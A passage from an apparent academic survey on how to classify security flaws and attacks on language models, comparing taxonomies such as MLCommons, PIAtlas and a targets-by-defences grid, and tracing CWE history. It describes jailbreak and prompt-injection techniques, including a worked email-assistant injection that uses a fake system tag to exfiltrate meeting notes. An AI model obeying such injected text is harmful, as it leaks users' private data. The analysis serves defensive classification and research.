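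Describing each flaw by a set of conditions handles levels of abstraction fairly well, since a general condition includes the more specific ones beneath it. Bishop was less sure about viewpoint, and suggested that each flaw might need a separate set of conditions for each viewpoint. The note also only hypothesizes that every flaw has a unique smallest set. It defines the distance between two flaws as the number of conditions they share, which puts flaws with nothing in common at distance zero, so the number is useful as a measure of similarity rather than distance.

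### What makes a property fit to classify by

In the Purdue doctoral thesis *Software Vulnerability Analysis*, Krsul (1998) applied the same kind of test to the individual properties that schemes use. Krsul required each property to be objective, so that the classifier observes it in the object rather than supplying it from personal judgement. It must also be deterministic, with a clear procedure for finding its value. It must be repeatable, so that several people working independently get the same value. And it must be specific, so that the value is unique and unambiguous.

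Few existing schemes passed these tests. Bishop's 1995 taxonomy classified flaws partly by when they entered the software. "During development" meant that every version up to the current one had the flaw, and "during maintenance" meant that the flaw appeared in some later version and stayed. Krsul imagined a flaw present only in versions 1.1 and 3.1, which fits neither definition if they are read strictly. LLM attacks could easily produce such cases, since a jailbreak might work on one release of a model, fail on the next and work again on a third.

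Other properties failed because nobody could observe them. Carl Landwehr and colleagues divided flaws into intentional and inadvertent ones, but Krsul pointed out that there is no procedure for establishing a programmer's intention. John Howard's 1997 scheme for network attacks began with the type of attacker, but this was on record for only 0.8% of the attacks he wanted to classify.

Krsul also criticized a scheme that classified programming errors by the change needed to correct them. If a loop writes one item too many into a list, a programmer can lengthen the list, shorten the loop or add a check that stops it in time, so the error has no definite class until somebody chooses a repair. A scheme that sorted LLM attacks by countermeasure would have the same problem, because a developer could stop the email attack with defences as different as stripping out fake tags and making the assistant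 ask before it sends anything.

For trees, Krsul added the old rule that each branching point should have only one basis of division. A branching point that separates race conditions (errors of timing, as in xterm) from configuration problems breaks the rule, because a flaw can be both. So would one that separated LLM attacks that use a persona from those that arrive in a document. Krsul broke up one such tree into separate yes-or-no features, such as whether exploiting the flaw lets a user modify data against policy. These features cover only the immediate effect, because root access lets an attacker do everything, and any flaw that gives root access would otherwise belong under every threat.

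### Which criteria anyone can check

Howard and Longstaff (1998), in *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*, took six criteria from the security author Edward Amoroso. Categories should be mutually exclusive, exhaustive, unambiguous, repeatable, accepted and useful. They added that any taxonomy is an approximation and will probably fall short on some of these.

Lindqvist and Jonsson (1997), in *How to systematically classify computer security intrusions*, focused more on who does the classifying. They took the viewpoint of the system's owner so that more people than developers and vendors could use the scheme, and they classified an intrusion's technique separately from its result. Undercoffer, Joshi and colleagues (2004), in *Using DAML + OIL to classify intrusive behaviours*, describe the scheme as relying on what the owner can observe from outside. Fixing the viewpoint in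 this way solves half of the xterm problem, whereas CWE keeps several viewpoints side by side in separate views.

The six criteria differ in what evidence could show that a classification meets them. Experiments can test repeatability, which is much the same as inter-coder reliability. The result applies only to the people and attacks in the experiment, but anyone can run it again with others. A single attack that meets the definitions of two categories refutes exclusivity. Krsul used such a case against Howard's scheme, which had separate categories for "autonomous agents" and "toolkits", although by Howard's definition a toolkit may contain autonomous agents. (Both categories are still in the 1998 version.) Logic alone can sometimes establish exclusivity, for example when one category is for texts that contain an angle bracket and the other is for texts that don't.

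Exhaustiveness is harder to establish, because however many attacks fit the categories, the next one may not. A single attack that fits nowhere disproves it. Howard and Longstaff quote Fred Cohen, who had compiled long lists of attacks, as saying that there are "a potentially infinite number of different problems". An author can always make a scheme exhaustive by adding a category called "other", but this gives no information about the attacks placed there. Howard and Longstaff criticised Landwehr's taxonomy for containing several such categories.

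A claim that a list is exhaustive can become outdated as new attacks appear. Howard and Longstaff's list of attackers' tools has eight entries, from physical attack to data tap, and based on their experience they called it "currently an exhaustive list". The tool in the email attack is a sentence in a document. It could be called a script, or social engineering directed at a program, but Howard and Longstaff had neither in mind. Asking for proof that a list is complete is pointless, but an auditor can reasonably ask how many recent attacks were classified as "other".

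Acceptance and usefulness depend on who is using the scheme, and only time shows whether it has them.

### The email attack under the same test

The email attack, with its instruction hidden in a document, looks different to each party, just as the xterm flaw does.

The classification of this fault depends on the viewpoint. Viewed as a fault in the model, it is a misidentified speaker, because the model treats the attacker's words as coming from the system or the user. Viewed as a fault in the application, it is a missing authorisation check, because the assistant sends private notes to an unknown address without asking anyone. The attacker would call it data theft through a planted document. The classification also depends on the level of abstraction. A programmer looking at the raw input might report an unfiltered tag, while a system architect might report that the design has no boundary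 between instructions and data.

All of these descriptions are correct, and they lead to different repairs. A catalogue that offered "mistaken speaker", "missing authorisation" and "data theft" as alternatives would therefore fail the test, as Protection Analysis did. PIAtlas avoids this failure because its three labels for the email attack all come from the wording and so share one viewpoint. But they leave out the assistant's permission to send mail, which may be what the application's developer most wants to know about.

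The email attack also fits Bishop and Bailey's definition of an attack, which Krsul quotes, as a sequence of authorised steps that ends in an unauthorised state. The assistant is allowed to read documents, read the notes and send mail, but the outcome is unauthorised. Krsul objected that such a definition is hard to apply because what counts as an unauthorised state depends on what each program is for. This objection is even stronger for an assistant whose purpose changes with every request, since sending the notes to the same address would be proper if the user had asked for it.

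Bishop's later method would replace the competing labels with a list of conditions:

1. The text of the document reaches the model.
2. The model acts on that text as if someone with authority had written it.
3. The assistant can read the meeting notes.
4. The assistant can send mail to an outside address without asking.

If any one of these fails, the attack fails. The list also covers both the model's side and the application's side in one description, so nobody has to choose between them.

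The second condition is harder to apply to language models. The length check in fingerd was either present or absent, but a model may follow the hidden instruction in some attempts and not in others, and training may make this rarer without ending it. To answer yes or no, someone has to name a model and set a threshold, such as success in more than one attempt in ten. Choosing the threshold brings back some of the judgement Krsul wanted to remove, although writing it down at least lets others repeat the measurement.

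### Whether each attack should have only one class

Bishop and Bailey required each vulnerability to fall into exactly one class, but Bishop later allowed several because a vulnerability can rarely be described in only one way. The xterm flaw, for example, depends both on timing and on who may change the files in a directory, so Bishop wanted it grouped with other flaws of each kind.

Undercoffer and colleagues came to a similar view after analysing more than 4,000 classes of computer vulnerability and attack. They argued that security does not divide into mutually exclusive classes, and that some attacks combine two or more abnormal conditions. Their scheme therefore lets a class have several parents. For example, a SYN flood ties up a computer with half-finished connections. It belongs under both denial of service and TCP, the network protocol it abuses, so someone who searches for either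 will find it.

The best example from Undercoffer and colleagues is the attack associated with the hacker Kevin Mitnick. The attacker floods computer A so that it cannot reply, predicts the sequence numbers that computer B will use, and then impersonates A to B. The researchers note that a detection system on either computer alone would miss the attack. A scheme that allows only one label per attack would record the flood, the prediction or the impersonation, but not all three.

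Howard and Longstaff tried to keep categories exclusive by classifying smaller units. In their scheme, an attack is a chain with five links: a tool, a vulnerability, an action, a target and an unauthorised result. An incident is a group of attacks. They would presumably record Mitnick's work as one incident containing several attacks. This works well when the attacker uses one method after another, but less well for the email attack, in which the fake tag and the claim to be the user appear in the same few lines and act together.

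Incident handlers have come to accept overlap between categories. Trusted Introducer's *Incident Classification Taxonomy*, intended for use between response teams, warns that an incident may need more than one classification. It also advises organisations to exchange only the main categories, because the subcategories cause confusion.

The argument against requiring mutually exclusive categories is convincing when an attack has several necessary conditions, since no fact about the attack makes one of them the real cause. But dropping the requirement makes statistics less tidy. It also makes a bad scheme harder to expose, because overlap no longer counts as evidence against it. Bishop and Krsul both reduce this problem by turning categories into yes-or-no questions. An attack may get a yes to several questions, but it should get only one answer to each. A single attack that deserves both answers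 shows that the question is badly framed.

For LLM attacks, this seems the right place to require exclusivity. A benchmark team that needs one label per prompt can still get one by ranking the questions in a fixed order of priority, as long as it presents the order as a convention and does not treat the resulting percentages as a measure of which causes matter most.

### A method for building taxonomies

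Counterexamples can show that a classification is faulty, but they give only limited help in building a better one. In 2013 Robert Nickerson, Upkar Varshney and Jan Muntermann published a procedure for building taxonomies, intended for information systems researchers. They define a taxonomy as a set of dimensions, each with at least two possible characteristics, in which every object has exactly one characteristic in each dimension. The MLCommons jailbreak taxonomy uses their procedure.

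The builders of a classification start with its users and purpose, and derive from them a meta-characteristic, a property from which all the others must follow. For the owner of an email assistant who wants to choose defences, it might be "what the owner could change to stop the attack". This partly addresses the xterm problem, because the builders must choose a viewpoint before they create any categories.

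They then work in rounds, each either top-down or bottom-up. In a top-down round, they propose dimensions from theory and check whether real objects fit. In a bottom-up round, they examine a batch of objects, look for shared characteristics and group these into dimensions. Suppose a top-down round produces the dimension "whom the text claims to come from", with the characteristics "system", "user" and "nobody". The email attack claims to come from both the system and the user, which breaks the rule that each object has exactly one characteristic per dimension. The builders can add "both" or split the dimension into two yes-or-no questions. Either fix changes the taxonomy, so they need at least one more round.

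Under the method, the builders can stop only when they have examined all the objects or a representative sample, and the last round has not added, merged or split anything. The classification must have no duplicate dimensions or characteristics, and every characteristic must have at least one real example. The builders must also judge the result to be concise, robust, comprehensive, extendible and explanatory.

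Most conditions in the first group are easy to verify, but meeting them only shows that the taxonomy has stopped changing for the objects examined so far. An attack published the following week may require a new dimension. It is also unclear what counts as a representative sample when nobody knows the full range of attacks. The second group depends on the builders' own opinion, and Nickerson and colleagues left the question of how to measure such qualities to later research. None of the conditions requires anyone outside the team to apply the categories.

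Requiring a real example of every characteristic keeps out speculation, but also attacks that people can foresee and have not yet encountered. The requirement does not apply to combinations of characteristics, so some cells of the resulting grid can stay empty. Krsul's model of a good classification was the periodic table, whose gaps were correctly used to predict undiscovered elements. An empty cell in a grid of attacks might likewise point to something worth testing, or the combination might make no sense.

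The choice of meta-characteristic affects every later step. If one team starts from what the owner can change and another starts from how the attack text works, both may follow the method correctly and end up with different taxonomies. The method lets a third team choose between them only by asking which purpose is closer to its own.

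## How published LLM attack schemes divide the field

Published schemes for classifying LLM attacks were developed for many different purposes, and their categories rarely match. For the October 2026 paper that introduced PIAtlas, Damianakis and Psounis read every taxonomy, standard and set of labels for prompt injections and jailbreaks that they could find from 2022 to September 2026. They copied out all 1,488 categories from 44 schemes and compared each with the six classes of PIAtlas. They call the result a crosswalk.

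### What 44 schemes sort by

About half of the categories, 779, fit in at least one PIAtlas class, meaning they describe how the attacker built the text. The other 709 describe something else, such as how the text reached the model, what the attacker wanted, how the attacker found the text, or how much access the attacker had to the model. Many schemes mix several of these kinds of category.

The split between 779 and 709 is only a rough measure, because a scheme with many fine categories counts for more than one with a few broad ones. One scheme consists of forty persuasion techniques that all fall in the same PIAtlas class. Some of the 709 are also not kinds of attack. The entry for PromptInject, an early testing framework, includes settings of the target model such as its temperature, which controls how random the output is.

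Seven of the schemes illustrate the range. Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt published one of the earliest in 2023, which explains jailbreaks by how safety training fails. The organisers of HackAPrompt, a public competition, listed 29 techniques in the same year. NIST has a taxonomy of attacks on AI, and OWASP's 2026 risk list has an entry on prompt injection. MITRE, which runs CWE, also runs ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Two classifications of jailbreaks appeared in 2026, one by Giarrusso and colleagues and one by Hong and colleagues. The table shows where Damianakis and Psounis place each scheme.

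| Scheme | Main basis of division | Attacks covered | Labels per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, 2023 | Failure of safety training | Jailbreaks | Several |
| HackAPrompt, 2023 | How the attacker built the text | Direct injections, jailbreaks | Several |
| NIST, 2025 | Attacker's objective and capability | Injections, jailbreaks | Several |
| MITRE ATLAS, 2026 | Attacker's tactic and technique | Injections, jailbreaks | Several |
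| OWASP, 2026 | Delivery, propagation and encoding | Injections, jailbreaks | One per property |
| Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026 | Way of getting round safeguards | Direct injections, jailbreaks | Several |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | Attacker's access, technique and the model's vulnerability | Jailbreaks | Several, as parts of one attack |

Wei and colleagues named two ways that safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. A model learns both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can set one against the other. For example, the attacker may tell the model to begin its reply with words of agreement, which a refusal is unlikely to follow. The second is mismatched generalisation, where a model can understand kinds of text that its safety training never covered. For example, it may be able to read a request in Base64, a standard way of writing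 data as letters and digits, without having learned to refuse harmful requests in that form. Wei and colleagues built most of the 30 jailbreak methods they tested from these two ideas, and some methods use both.

Schemes group attacks differently depending on what they classify them by. A request in Base64 and a request in a rare language would both be cases of mismatched generalisation, but HackAPrompt lists encoding and translation as separate techniques. NIST's scheme would separate two Base64 attacks if one attacker wanted private data and the other wanted to make the system unusable.

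Even schemes that classify attacks by their text draw the category boundaries differently. HackAPrompt has 29 techniques, while the benchmark Open-Prompt-Injection has five. A 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues puts most hand-written attacks in a single category called "manual template". HackAPrompt's "context switching" covers attacks that PIAtlas spreads over three classes. Only eight of the 29 schemes in the main comparison have a category for text that imitates the format of the conversation. ATLAS has one, but NIST and OWASP do not, so neither has a name for the fake system tag in the email attack.

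Damianakis and Psounis regard the crosswalk as an external test of PIAtlas, because none of the 1,488 categories needed a seventh class. They call this evidence, not proof, and it is fairly weak. They placed the categories themselves, and a category that fitted none of the six classes could go under one of eight other headings, such as delivery or goal. They also allowed alternative placements. For example, the members of "cognitive manipulation", a category from the security company HiddenLayer, fall in five of the six classes. Such a placement shows that PIAtlas can accommodate the category, but gives no reason to prefer PIAtlas's way of dividing it.

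### MLCommons: one leaf for each prompt

Maple and colleagues designed version 0.7 of the MLCommons taxonomy, published in February 2026, as part of a benchmark. A tester first gives the model a set of ordinary requests and grades its answers, then rewrites the same requests with jailbreak techniques and measures how much worse the model does. The taxonomy determines which techniques go into the test and how the tester breaks down the results. Maple and colleagues derived six requirements from this use.

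| Requirement | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| R1. Cover only single prompts to a finished model | Nobody can tell whether a failure came from the prompt or from the system around it |
| R2. Divide first by mechanism | Attacks that work in different ways disappear into one category, such as "policy evasion" |
| R3. Put each prompt in exactly one leaf | A prompt counts more than once and makes coverage look better than it is |
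| R4. Use one criterion at each branching point | A new attack fits in several places |
| R5. Back each category with prompts that testers can run | Categories stay too abstract to test |
| R6. Cover the main families of jailbreak | The benchmark tests role-play and misses attacks that cause many real failures |

R4 is the old rule Krsul applied to software flaws. Maple and colleagues use "mechanism" to mean the way a prompt manipulates the model, not the harm that results.

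The tree has four main branches. Perturbation changes the surface of a request but keeps its meaning, as typos and paraphrases do. Encoding abuse changes how the text is represented, for example by converting it to Base64 or wrapping it in a data format. Overt carriers are open attempts to override the rules, such as personas and orders to ignore previous instructions. Composition and ordering covers attacks that depend on how the attacker arranges the parts, for example by splitting a request into fragments for the model to join.

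The branches do not fully meet the requirements. Maple and colleagues' perturbation branch includes algorithmically optimised text, and their composition and ordering branch includes attacks that an algorithm assembles piece by piece. Optimisation is a way of finding an attack, so it adds a second criterion to a tree that is supposed to divide by mechanism. R6 also lists translation among the families to cover, although the stated scope excludes multilingual attacks.

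The team drafted the tree from existing knowledge and then tested it against attacks from the literature. They searched four databases for work from 2015 to 2025 and added lists kept by practitioners, because several important jailbreaks appeared there first. A separate rule lets them add an attack that suddenly becomes prominent, for instance through press coverage or a vendor's warning. After each round of changes, they placed all the collected attacks in the tree again.

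The stopping rules follow the method of Nickerson and colleagues. For a tree, they require, among other things, that every leaf have a real example and that every collected attack fit exactly one leaf.

The condition that every attack fits one leaf is easier to meet than it looks, because Maple and colleagues defer prompts with no dominant technique, which are the most likely to break it. The result shows that the leaves suit the remaining prompts, which may be enough for a benchmark that generates its own prompts.

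Maple and colleagues also rated eight earlier prompt-focused schemes against the six requirements. None met more than three, while their own scheme met all six. This was to be expected, because they wrote the requirements for a purpose the earlier schemes were not designed for.

### PIAtlas: six parts of a text

Damianakis and Psounis began by asking what an attacker could change in the text, other than the request itself, to make a model comply. The request might be, for example, that an email assistant send the meeting notes to an outside address. They describe the handling of an instruction as six decisions, each of which depends on a different part of the text, and they define one class for each part.

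| Decision | Part of the text | Class | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the text | Legibility | Obfuscation | A request in Base64 |
| Attribute it to a source | Apparent source | Structural spoofing | A fake system tag |
| Recognise and rank the instruction | The instruction itself | Instruction manipulation | An order to drop earlier instructions |
| Weigh the reasons for complying | Reason to comply | Social engineering | A claim to be the user |
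| Judge the request in its situation | World or role | Scenario framing | A persona without rules |
| Choose the form of the response | Form of the response | Output coercion | A ban on refusing |

The six classes contain 34 techniques and 131 more specific forms. Within each class, a single criterion separates the techniques. Social engineering techniques, for instance, are divided by the principle of persuasion they use, and structural spoofing techniques by the trusted element that the text imitates.

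Annotators label spans rather than whole attacks. A span is the shortest stretch of text that changes one of the six parts. If two classes' definitions fit the same span, the annotator asks which part the words change. Only obfuscation can share a span with another class, because an attacker can encode any of the others. Damianakis and Psounis compare the classes to chemical elements, which each have one place in the periodic table but can combine in a molecule. Howard and Longstaff similarly kept categories exclusive by classifying units smaller than an incident.

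Annotators apply the tests in a fixed order. They decode any hidden text first, because the other tests need the decoded words. They then check for structural spoofing, output coercion, scenario framing, social engineering and finally instruction manipulation. A plain command that passes no other test counts only as instruction manipulation.

Short rules settle the common disputes over how to classify an attack. A claim of authority is structural spoofing if the attacker makes it with a tag and social engineering if it is in prose. Giving the model a persona is scenario framing, but a human's claim to hold some position is social engineering. Arguing that the model should not refuse is social engineering, while forbidding it to refuse is output coercion. White text on a white page is a matter of delivery, because the model receives it as ordinary text, whereas invisible characters that reach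 the model are obfuscation.

The rules for changing the classes are unusually explicit. A new class must meet four criteria:

- C1: it works through a mechanism that no existing class covers.
- C2: it cannot become a technique of an existing class without a change in how it works.
- C3: it appears in at least three independent public sources or incidents.
- C4: some defence targets it that differs from the defences against the other classes.

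Two classes merge if models read both parts of the text in one decision (R1), or if all the techniques of one class fit in the other with no change to how they work (R2). These rules are unrelated to the MLCommons requirements also called R1 and R2.

Anyone can check C3 by counting sources, but C1 and C2 require a judgement about how an attack works. Under C4, a new kind of attack that nobody knows how to stop cannot become a class, because it has no defence of its own. This is a drawback, since such an attack may be the kind that most needs a name.

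So far the rules have kept the number of classes at six. When an attacker moves towards a forbidden request over several messages, Damianakis and Psounis classify the messages as social engineering, because each relies on what the model has already agreed to, and treat the spread over several turns as delivery. They put long series of invented dialogues, in which an assistant always complies, under structural spoofing. They accept that other numbers of classes are possible. For example, social engineering and scenario framing could sensibly be merged, but annotators could then no longer distinguish an argument for complying from an altered setting.

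### A grid of targets and defences

Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), a team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, wanted to find out which attacks public benchmarks leave untested. For *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, they drew on a much larger body of literature, using a language model to extract attacks from 932 papers. They then merged different names for the same attack, which left 2,521 distinct groups, and arranged these in a tree with 507 leaves. They added 106 of the leaves from other security literature and their own reasoning about threats, and no attack in the 932 papers fits any of those. The MLCommons rules would have removed any leaf without a real example.

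The tree follows the way researchers study attacks. For the audit, Iyer and colleagues also placed every leaf in a grid with four rows and six columns. The rows are targets: safety and alignment bypass, system and tool hijacking, information exfiltration (the theft of data) and service disruption. They are taken from STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat that software engineers use. Iyer and colleagues leave out the other two STRIDE threats, spoofing and repudiation, because they consider them inapplicable to attacks on a deployed model. The email attack uses spoofing, since its text is written to look as if it came from somebody else, but spoofing isn't its target.

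The columns are the defences that attacks bypass. Iyer and colleagues define each column by the ideal defence that would stop its attacks.

| Column | Defence that would stop the attack |
|---|---|
| Instructional | A model that perfectly respects the ranking of instructions |
| Persuasion | Safety training that resists social manipulation |
| Obfuscation | A model that perfectly decodes every representation |
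| Cross-modal | Safety measures that work equally for text, images and sound |
| Indirect injection | A model that perfectly separates the privileges of system, user and outside data |
| Model internals | Protection built into the model's architecture |

GCG, an algorithm that searches for a string of tokens that makes a model comply, shows how the tree and the grid differ. The algorithm belongs with methods for generating attacks in the tree, but in the grid Iyer and colleagues classify the string it produces under safety bypass and obfuscation.

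Another rule separates the first two rows. An attack targets safety if it succeeds when the model writes something harmful, and it targets the system if it succeeds when the model takes an action, such as calling a tool. This distinction is useful to defenders because output filters help with the first kind and permission limits help with the second.

The columns have the same fault that Krsul found in schemes that sorted programming errors by how they were fixed. More than one ideal defence can stop the same attack. A model that perfectly respected the ranking of instructions would ignore the hidden text in the email attack, because text in a document ranks below the user's request. A model that perfectly separated outside data from the user's words would also ignore it. The email attack therefore fits both the instructional and the indirect injection columns.

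Iyer and colleagues also assume that most attacks get round a single defence. Five of the 24 cells contain no leaves, and they explain two of these by saying an attack there would have to defeat two defences at once. One is the cell for indirect injections that produce forbidden content, where the text must first pass as an instruction and then overcome the model's safety training. The team found that demonstrated attacks of this kind usually hide a persuasive or encoded message inside the injected text. Because each leaf has only one cell, the scheme either puts these attacks in another column or leaves them out.

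The team describes the grid's dimensions as "design choices, not natural kinds" and admits that the grid loses nuance when an attack spans several cells. In Boyd's terms, they don't claim that the attacks in a cell share a common cause. The grid only has to show large gaps in testing, which it can do even if some of its boundaries are arbitrary.

### The email attack under the three designs

The email attack gets a different result from each design.

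| Design | Label | What the label records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLCommons v0.7 | None | Nothing, because the attack is out of scope | Everything |
| PIAtlas | Structural spoofing, social engineering and instruction manipulation | The fake tag, the claim to be the user, the added step | The document, the theft of the notes, the permission to send mail |
| Iyer grid | Information exfiltration by indirect injection | The theft and the untrusted source | The fake tag, the claim to be the user, the added step |

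MLCommons excludes the email attack because the text arrives in a document, and the attack is not a jailbreak either. But suppose a user typed similar text to get forbidden content from a chatbot, so that the tree applied. The fake tag looks like encoding abuse, which includes structured wrappers. The claim about who is speaking looks like an overt carrier. The instruction to do one thing before another looks like composition and ordering. If none of the three clearly dominates, the tester has to leave the prompt out.

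PIAtlas describes the wording best. At the level of techniques, its labels for the attack are an imitation of the delimiters that separate parts of a conversation, a claim of authority, and a step embedded in the user's task. Someone who wanted to write a similar attack, or train a model to resist one, would learn a good deal from these labels. But the labels would be the same if the attacker wanted the assistant to delete a calendar entry, or if the attack could not succeed because the assistant had no permission to send mail.

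The grid shows an application's owner more about what is at stake, but coders could reasonably choose either of two rows. They could choose exfiltration because the attacker wants information, or tool hijacking because the attack succeeds only when the assistant sends a message. The rule about output and action does not help, because it only separates hijacking from safety bypass. Two coders working for Iyer and colleagues disagreed in this way about an attack that extracts documents from a retrieval system.

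The paper treats exfiltration by indirect injection inconsistently. Its cell in the grid of leaves is empty, which Iyer and colleagues call a gap in the literature. But when they place benchmarks in the same grid, they mark that cell as covered, because AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test data theft through injected text. The leaves for these attacks are probably in the hijacking row, which contains 45 of the 49 indirect injection leaves. If so, the same attack can fall in one row when classified as a leaf and another when classified as a benchmark test.

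PIAtlas and the grid record almost entirely different facts about the email attack, so a catalogue could use both. Neither scheme records that the assistant is permitted to send mail without asking, because that permission is a property of the application, which neither one classifies.

### One label or several

Maple and colleagues want one label per prompt so that they can compare results. If a prompt can have several labels, teams may differ in how many they assign. Each category's success rate then depends partly on the coders' habits, and a change between two releases of the benchmark may have nothing to do with the models.

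In an invented example, a benchmark contains 100 attacks with a fake tag. Some use the tag alone and others also encode the request. The mix of these attacks changes between two releases of the benchmark, but the model stays the same.

| Release | Tag alone: successes | Tag with encoding: successes | All attacks with a tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 40% |
| Second | 4 of 20 | 48 of 80 | 52% |

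With multiple labels, the success rate for attacks with a fake tag rises from 40% to 52%, so the model appears to have become weaker. A benchmark that left out the combinations would correctly report 20% both times, but it would miss the 60% success rate of attacks that use both techniques.

Reporting each combination separately is a practical remedy only when the classes are few and broad. At the finer level of techniques, Damianakis and Psounis found 631 sets of labels among the 4,663 templates they took from benchmarks, an average of about seven templates per set. Few of those sets have enough templates for a reliable success rate.

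Damianakis and Psounis defend multiple labels because, they argue, most attacks are combinations. The low share of templates with only one class overstates this, since nearly all templates count as instruction manipulation. But they also report that 77% of templates have one or two classes, so about 23% have three or more. Those templates still combine at least two classes if instruction manipulation is ignored.

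The share is higher among attacks that people wrote against a working defence. Damianakis and Psounis also labelled 4,000 templates from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and could adjust their attempts. About 76% contained structural spoofing and 69% contained obfuscation, so at least 45% contained both. A language model assigned the labels and made some errors, but a modest correction would still leave a large share. A scheme that sets aside composites with no dominant technique could leave out many of these attacks.

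Choosing the dominant technique is also hard because it can differ between models. In the comparison with biology, attack B was an encoded persona prompt. One imaginary model needed only the encoding to comply, a second needed only the persona, and a third needed both. Under the MLCommons tree, B would be encoding abuse for the first model, an overt carrier for the second, and out of scope for the third. The tree requires one answer for all models, so the tester has to judge which technique looks dominant.

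PIAtlas avoids that choice. If the chatbot has a system prompt to override, B counts as obfuscation, scenario framing and instruction manipulation, and also as output coercion because it asks for an encoded answer. The list is the same for every model, but it doesn't distinguish the parts that helped the attack succeed from those that had no effect. Damianakis and Psounis do not claim that every labelled span contributed to an attack's success.

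Whether to give each attack one label or several depends largely on where the prompts come from. A benchmark team that writes its own prompts can use one technique in each, so single labels have few drawbacks if the team tests combinations elsewhere. A team that collects attacks from competitions or incidents cannot control how many techniques each one combines, so single labels would force it to discard many of the attacks or describe them badly.

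### What "mechanism" means in these schemes

The designs all aim to classify attacks by how they work, but they mean different things by this.

In the MLCommons benchmark, the mechanism is in practice the operation that the tester performed on a request. The tester knows which operation it was, and comparing the model's responses before and after gives causal evidence, because only the wording has changed. If a model reliably refuses a request in plain text but answers it in Base64, the encoding made the difference. The comparison does not show why the encoding worked. The model might have failed to recognise the request as harmful, or a filter in front of the model might have missed it. When a prompt comes from a forum, nobody has tested the unmodified request, so the label is only inferred from the text.

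Iyer and colleagues define an attack's mechanism as the defence that failed. They assigned attacks to columns based on descriptions in papers, without switching defences on and off to see which one mattered.

The six decisions in PIAtlas are more ambitious because they describe what a model does with a text. Damianakis and Psounis call them a simplified model of behaviour and say they do not correspond to parts of the model's architecture. They derived the decisions from how developers train and prompt models, how models imitate human writing, and known attacks. They also point out that OpenAI's Model Spec gives guidance on five of the six. But the Model Spec describes how a model should treat instructions, which is weak evidence of how it does treat them.

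The classes are probably surface categories with a causal explanation attached, because annotators apply every test to the text alone. In the crosswalk, Damianakis and Psounis place Wei and colleagues' two failures of safety training outside PIAtlas because those failures concern why attacks work, not how attackers build them. By that standard, PIAtlas classifies how attacks are built.

Classifying the strings that GCG produces by appearance gives a different label from classifying them by cause. The strings look like random characters, so PIAtlas usually labels them as obfuscation. But Damianakis and Psounis also say that the algorithm searches for a string that forces the model to begin with agreement, which is the effect they associate with output coercion. The Iyer grid also puts these strings under obfuscation, whose ideal defence is a model that decodes everything perfectly, but a meaningless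 string contains no hidden message to decode.

Obfuscation is also the class most likely to mix different causes. An encoded request may succeed because a separate filter reads only plain English, or because the model's own safety training did not cover encoded text. A better filter would fix the first problem but might not help with the second. PIAtlas must give both attacks the same label because their text can be identical.

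Damianakis and Psounis anticipate much of this. They present the six classes as an approximation and a hypothesis that evidence could overturn, and they accept that the same fake tag may work on one model and fail on another. They rely on the text because annotators can check it without guessing at the attacker's intentions, and because the labels do not go out of date when a new model appears. They also argue that the parts are real in at least one sense, because an attacker can change any one of them without changing the other five.

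That reply justifies using the text as evidence, but it does not establish the causes. An attacker may be able to change two parts separately even if the model does not process them separately. Still, the classes are much better than ones based on angle brackets. If the attacker retypes the fake tag with square brackets, the email attack is still structural spoofing, because that class covers any structure that imitates a trusted format. PIAtlas groups phrases by the job they appear to do, which is a plausible reading of the text but probably the wrong one for the GCG strings.

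Wei and colleagues came closer to testing why an attack works. According to the crosswalk, the methods they tried included controls. One attack told the model to begin with words of agreement, and its control asked for a harmless opening instead. If the attack succeeds much more often than the control, the agreement matters, not just the instruction about how to begin. Damianakis and Psounis could test their classes similarly, by changing one part of an attack at a time and recording the effect on several models.

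Experimenters can also test whether two classes should be merged under their rule. PIAtlas puts fake system tags and written claims to be the user in different classes, but both might work by making the model misidentify the speaker. Ye and colleagues found some evidence for this: models can treat user-style text as the user's even inside tool tags, although this finding concerns style more than explicit claims. If experiments showed that models use tags and prose together to identify the speaker, the rule would count against putting such claims and fake tags in separate classes.

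## What the revision histories of CWE, CAPEC and the LLM lists show

PIAtlas has careful rules for adding and merging classes, but it dates only from October 2026, so nobody knows how stable its labels will be when it is revised. CWE has been revised for twenty years. MITRE lists the changes in each release and has described its early mistakes in some detail, so CWE provides long-term evidence about stability. CAPEC, CWE's companion catalogue of attack patterns, and the newer lists of LLM risks have shorter histories for comparison.

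### From PLOVER to CWE 5.0

CWE grew out of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), an older MITRE list that gives each publicly known flaw in a particular product its own number. Thousands of CVE records may describe the same type of flaw, and CWE lists these types. According to MITRE's *History*, the CVE team began sorting flaws into groups around 1999, but the groups were too coarse to describe what code-checking tools could find.

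In 2005 MITRE produced a finer list called PLOVER, the Preliminary List of Vulnerability Examples for Researchers. Its compilers started from more than 1,400 real vulnerabilities and sorted them into 290 types and 28 groups. Martin, Christey and Jarzombek explained in *The Case for Common Flaw Enumeration* that buyers of code-checking tools needed a common list to compare what each tool covered. They avoided the word "vulnerability" because people also used it for bugs, attacks, threats and risks. They admitted that they had grouped the types only "in the most obvious and expeditious manner", and planned to arrange them later in three tiers, with five to ten broad groups at the top.

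In the same year, Katrina Tsipenyuk, Brian Chess and Gary McGraw published Seven Pernicious Kingdoms, a scheme for software developers. It has seven broad "kingdoms" of coding error, such as faulty input validation, and an eighth for the environment where the code runs. The first CWE list, in 2006, combined PLOVER, the kingdoms and several other schemes. Version 1.0 followed in 2008, and MITRE later added weaknesses in mobile applications (2014) and hardware (2020). According to MITRE's *CWE Version 5.0 and Schema 8.0 Now Available!* (2026), the October 2026 release has 956 weaknesses, or 1,477 entries including views and other groupings.

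### What had gone wrong by 2008

Combining so many sources caused problems almost immediately. Christey (2008), in *The Evolution of the CWE Development and Research Views*, recalls that many people took turns editing the catalogue and put everything into one rough hierarchy. Users struggled to find the right number for a flaw and often chose the wrong one. The editors had the same difficulty, so they sometimes added duplicate entries.

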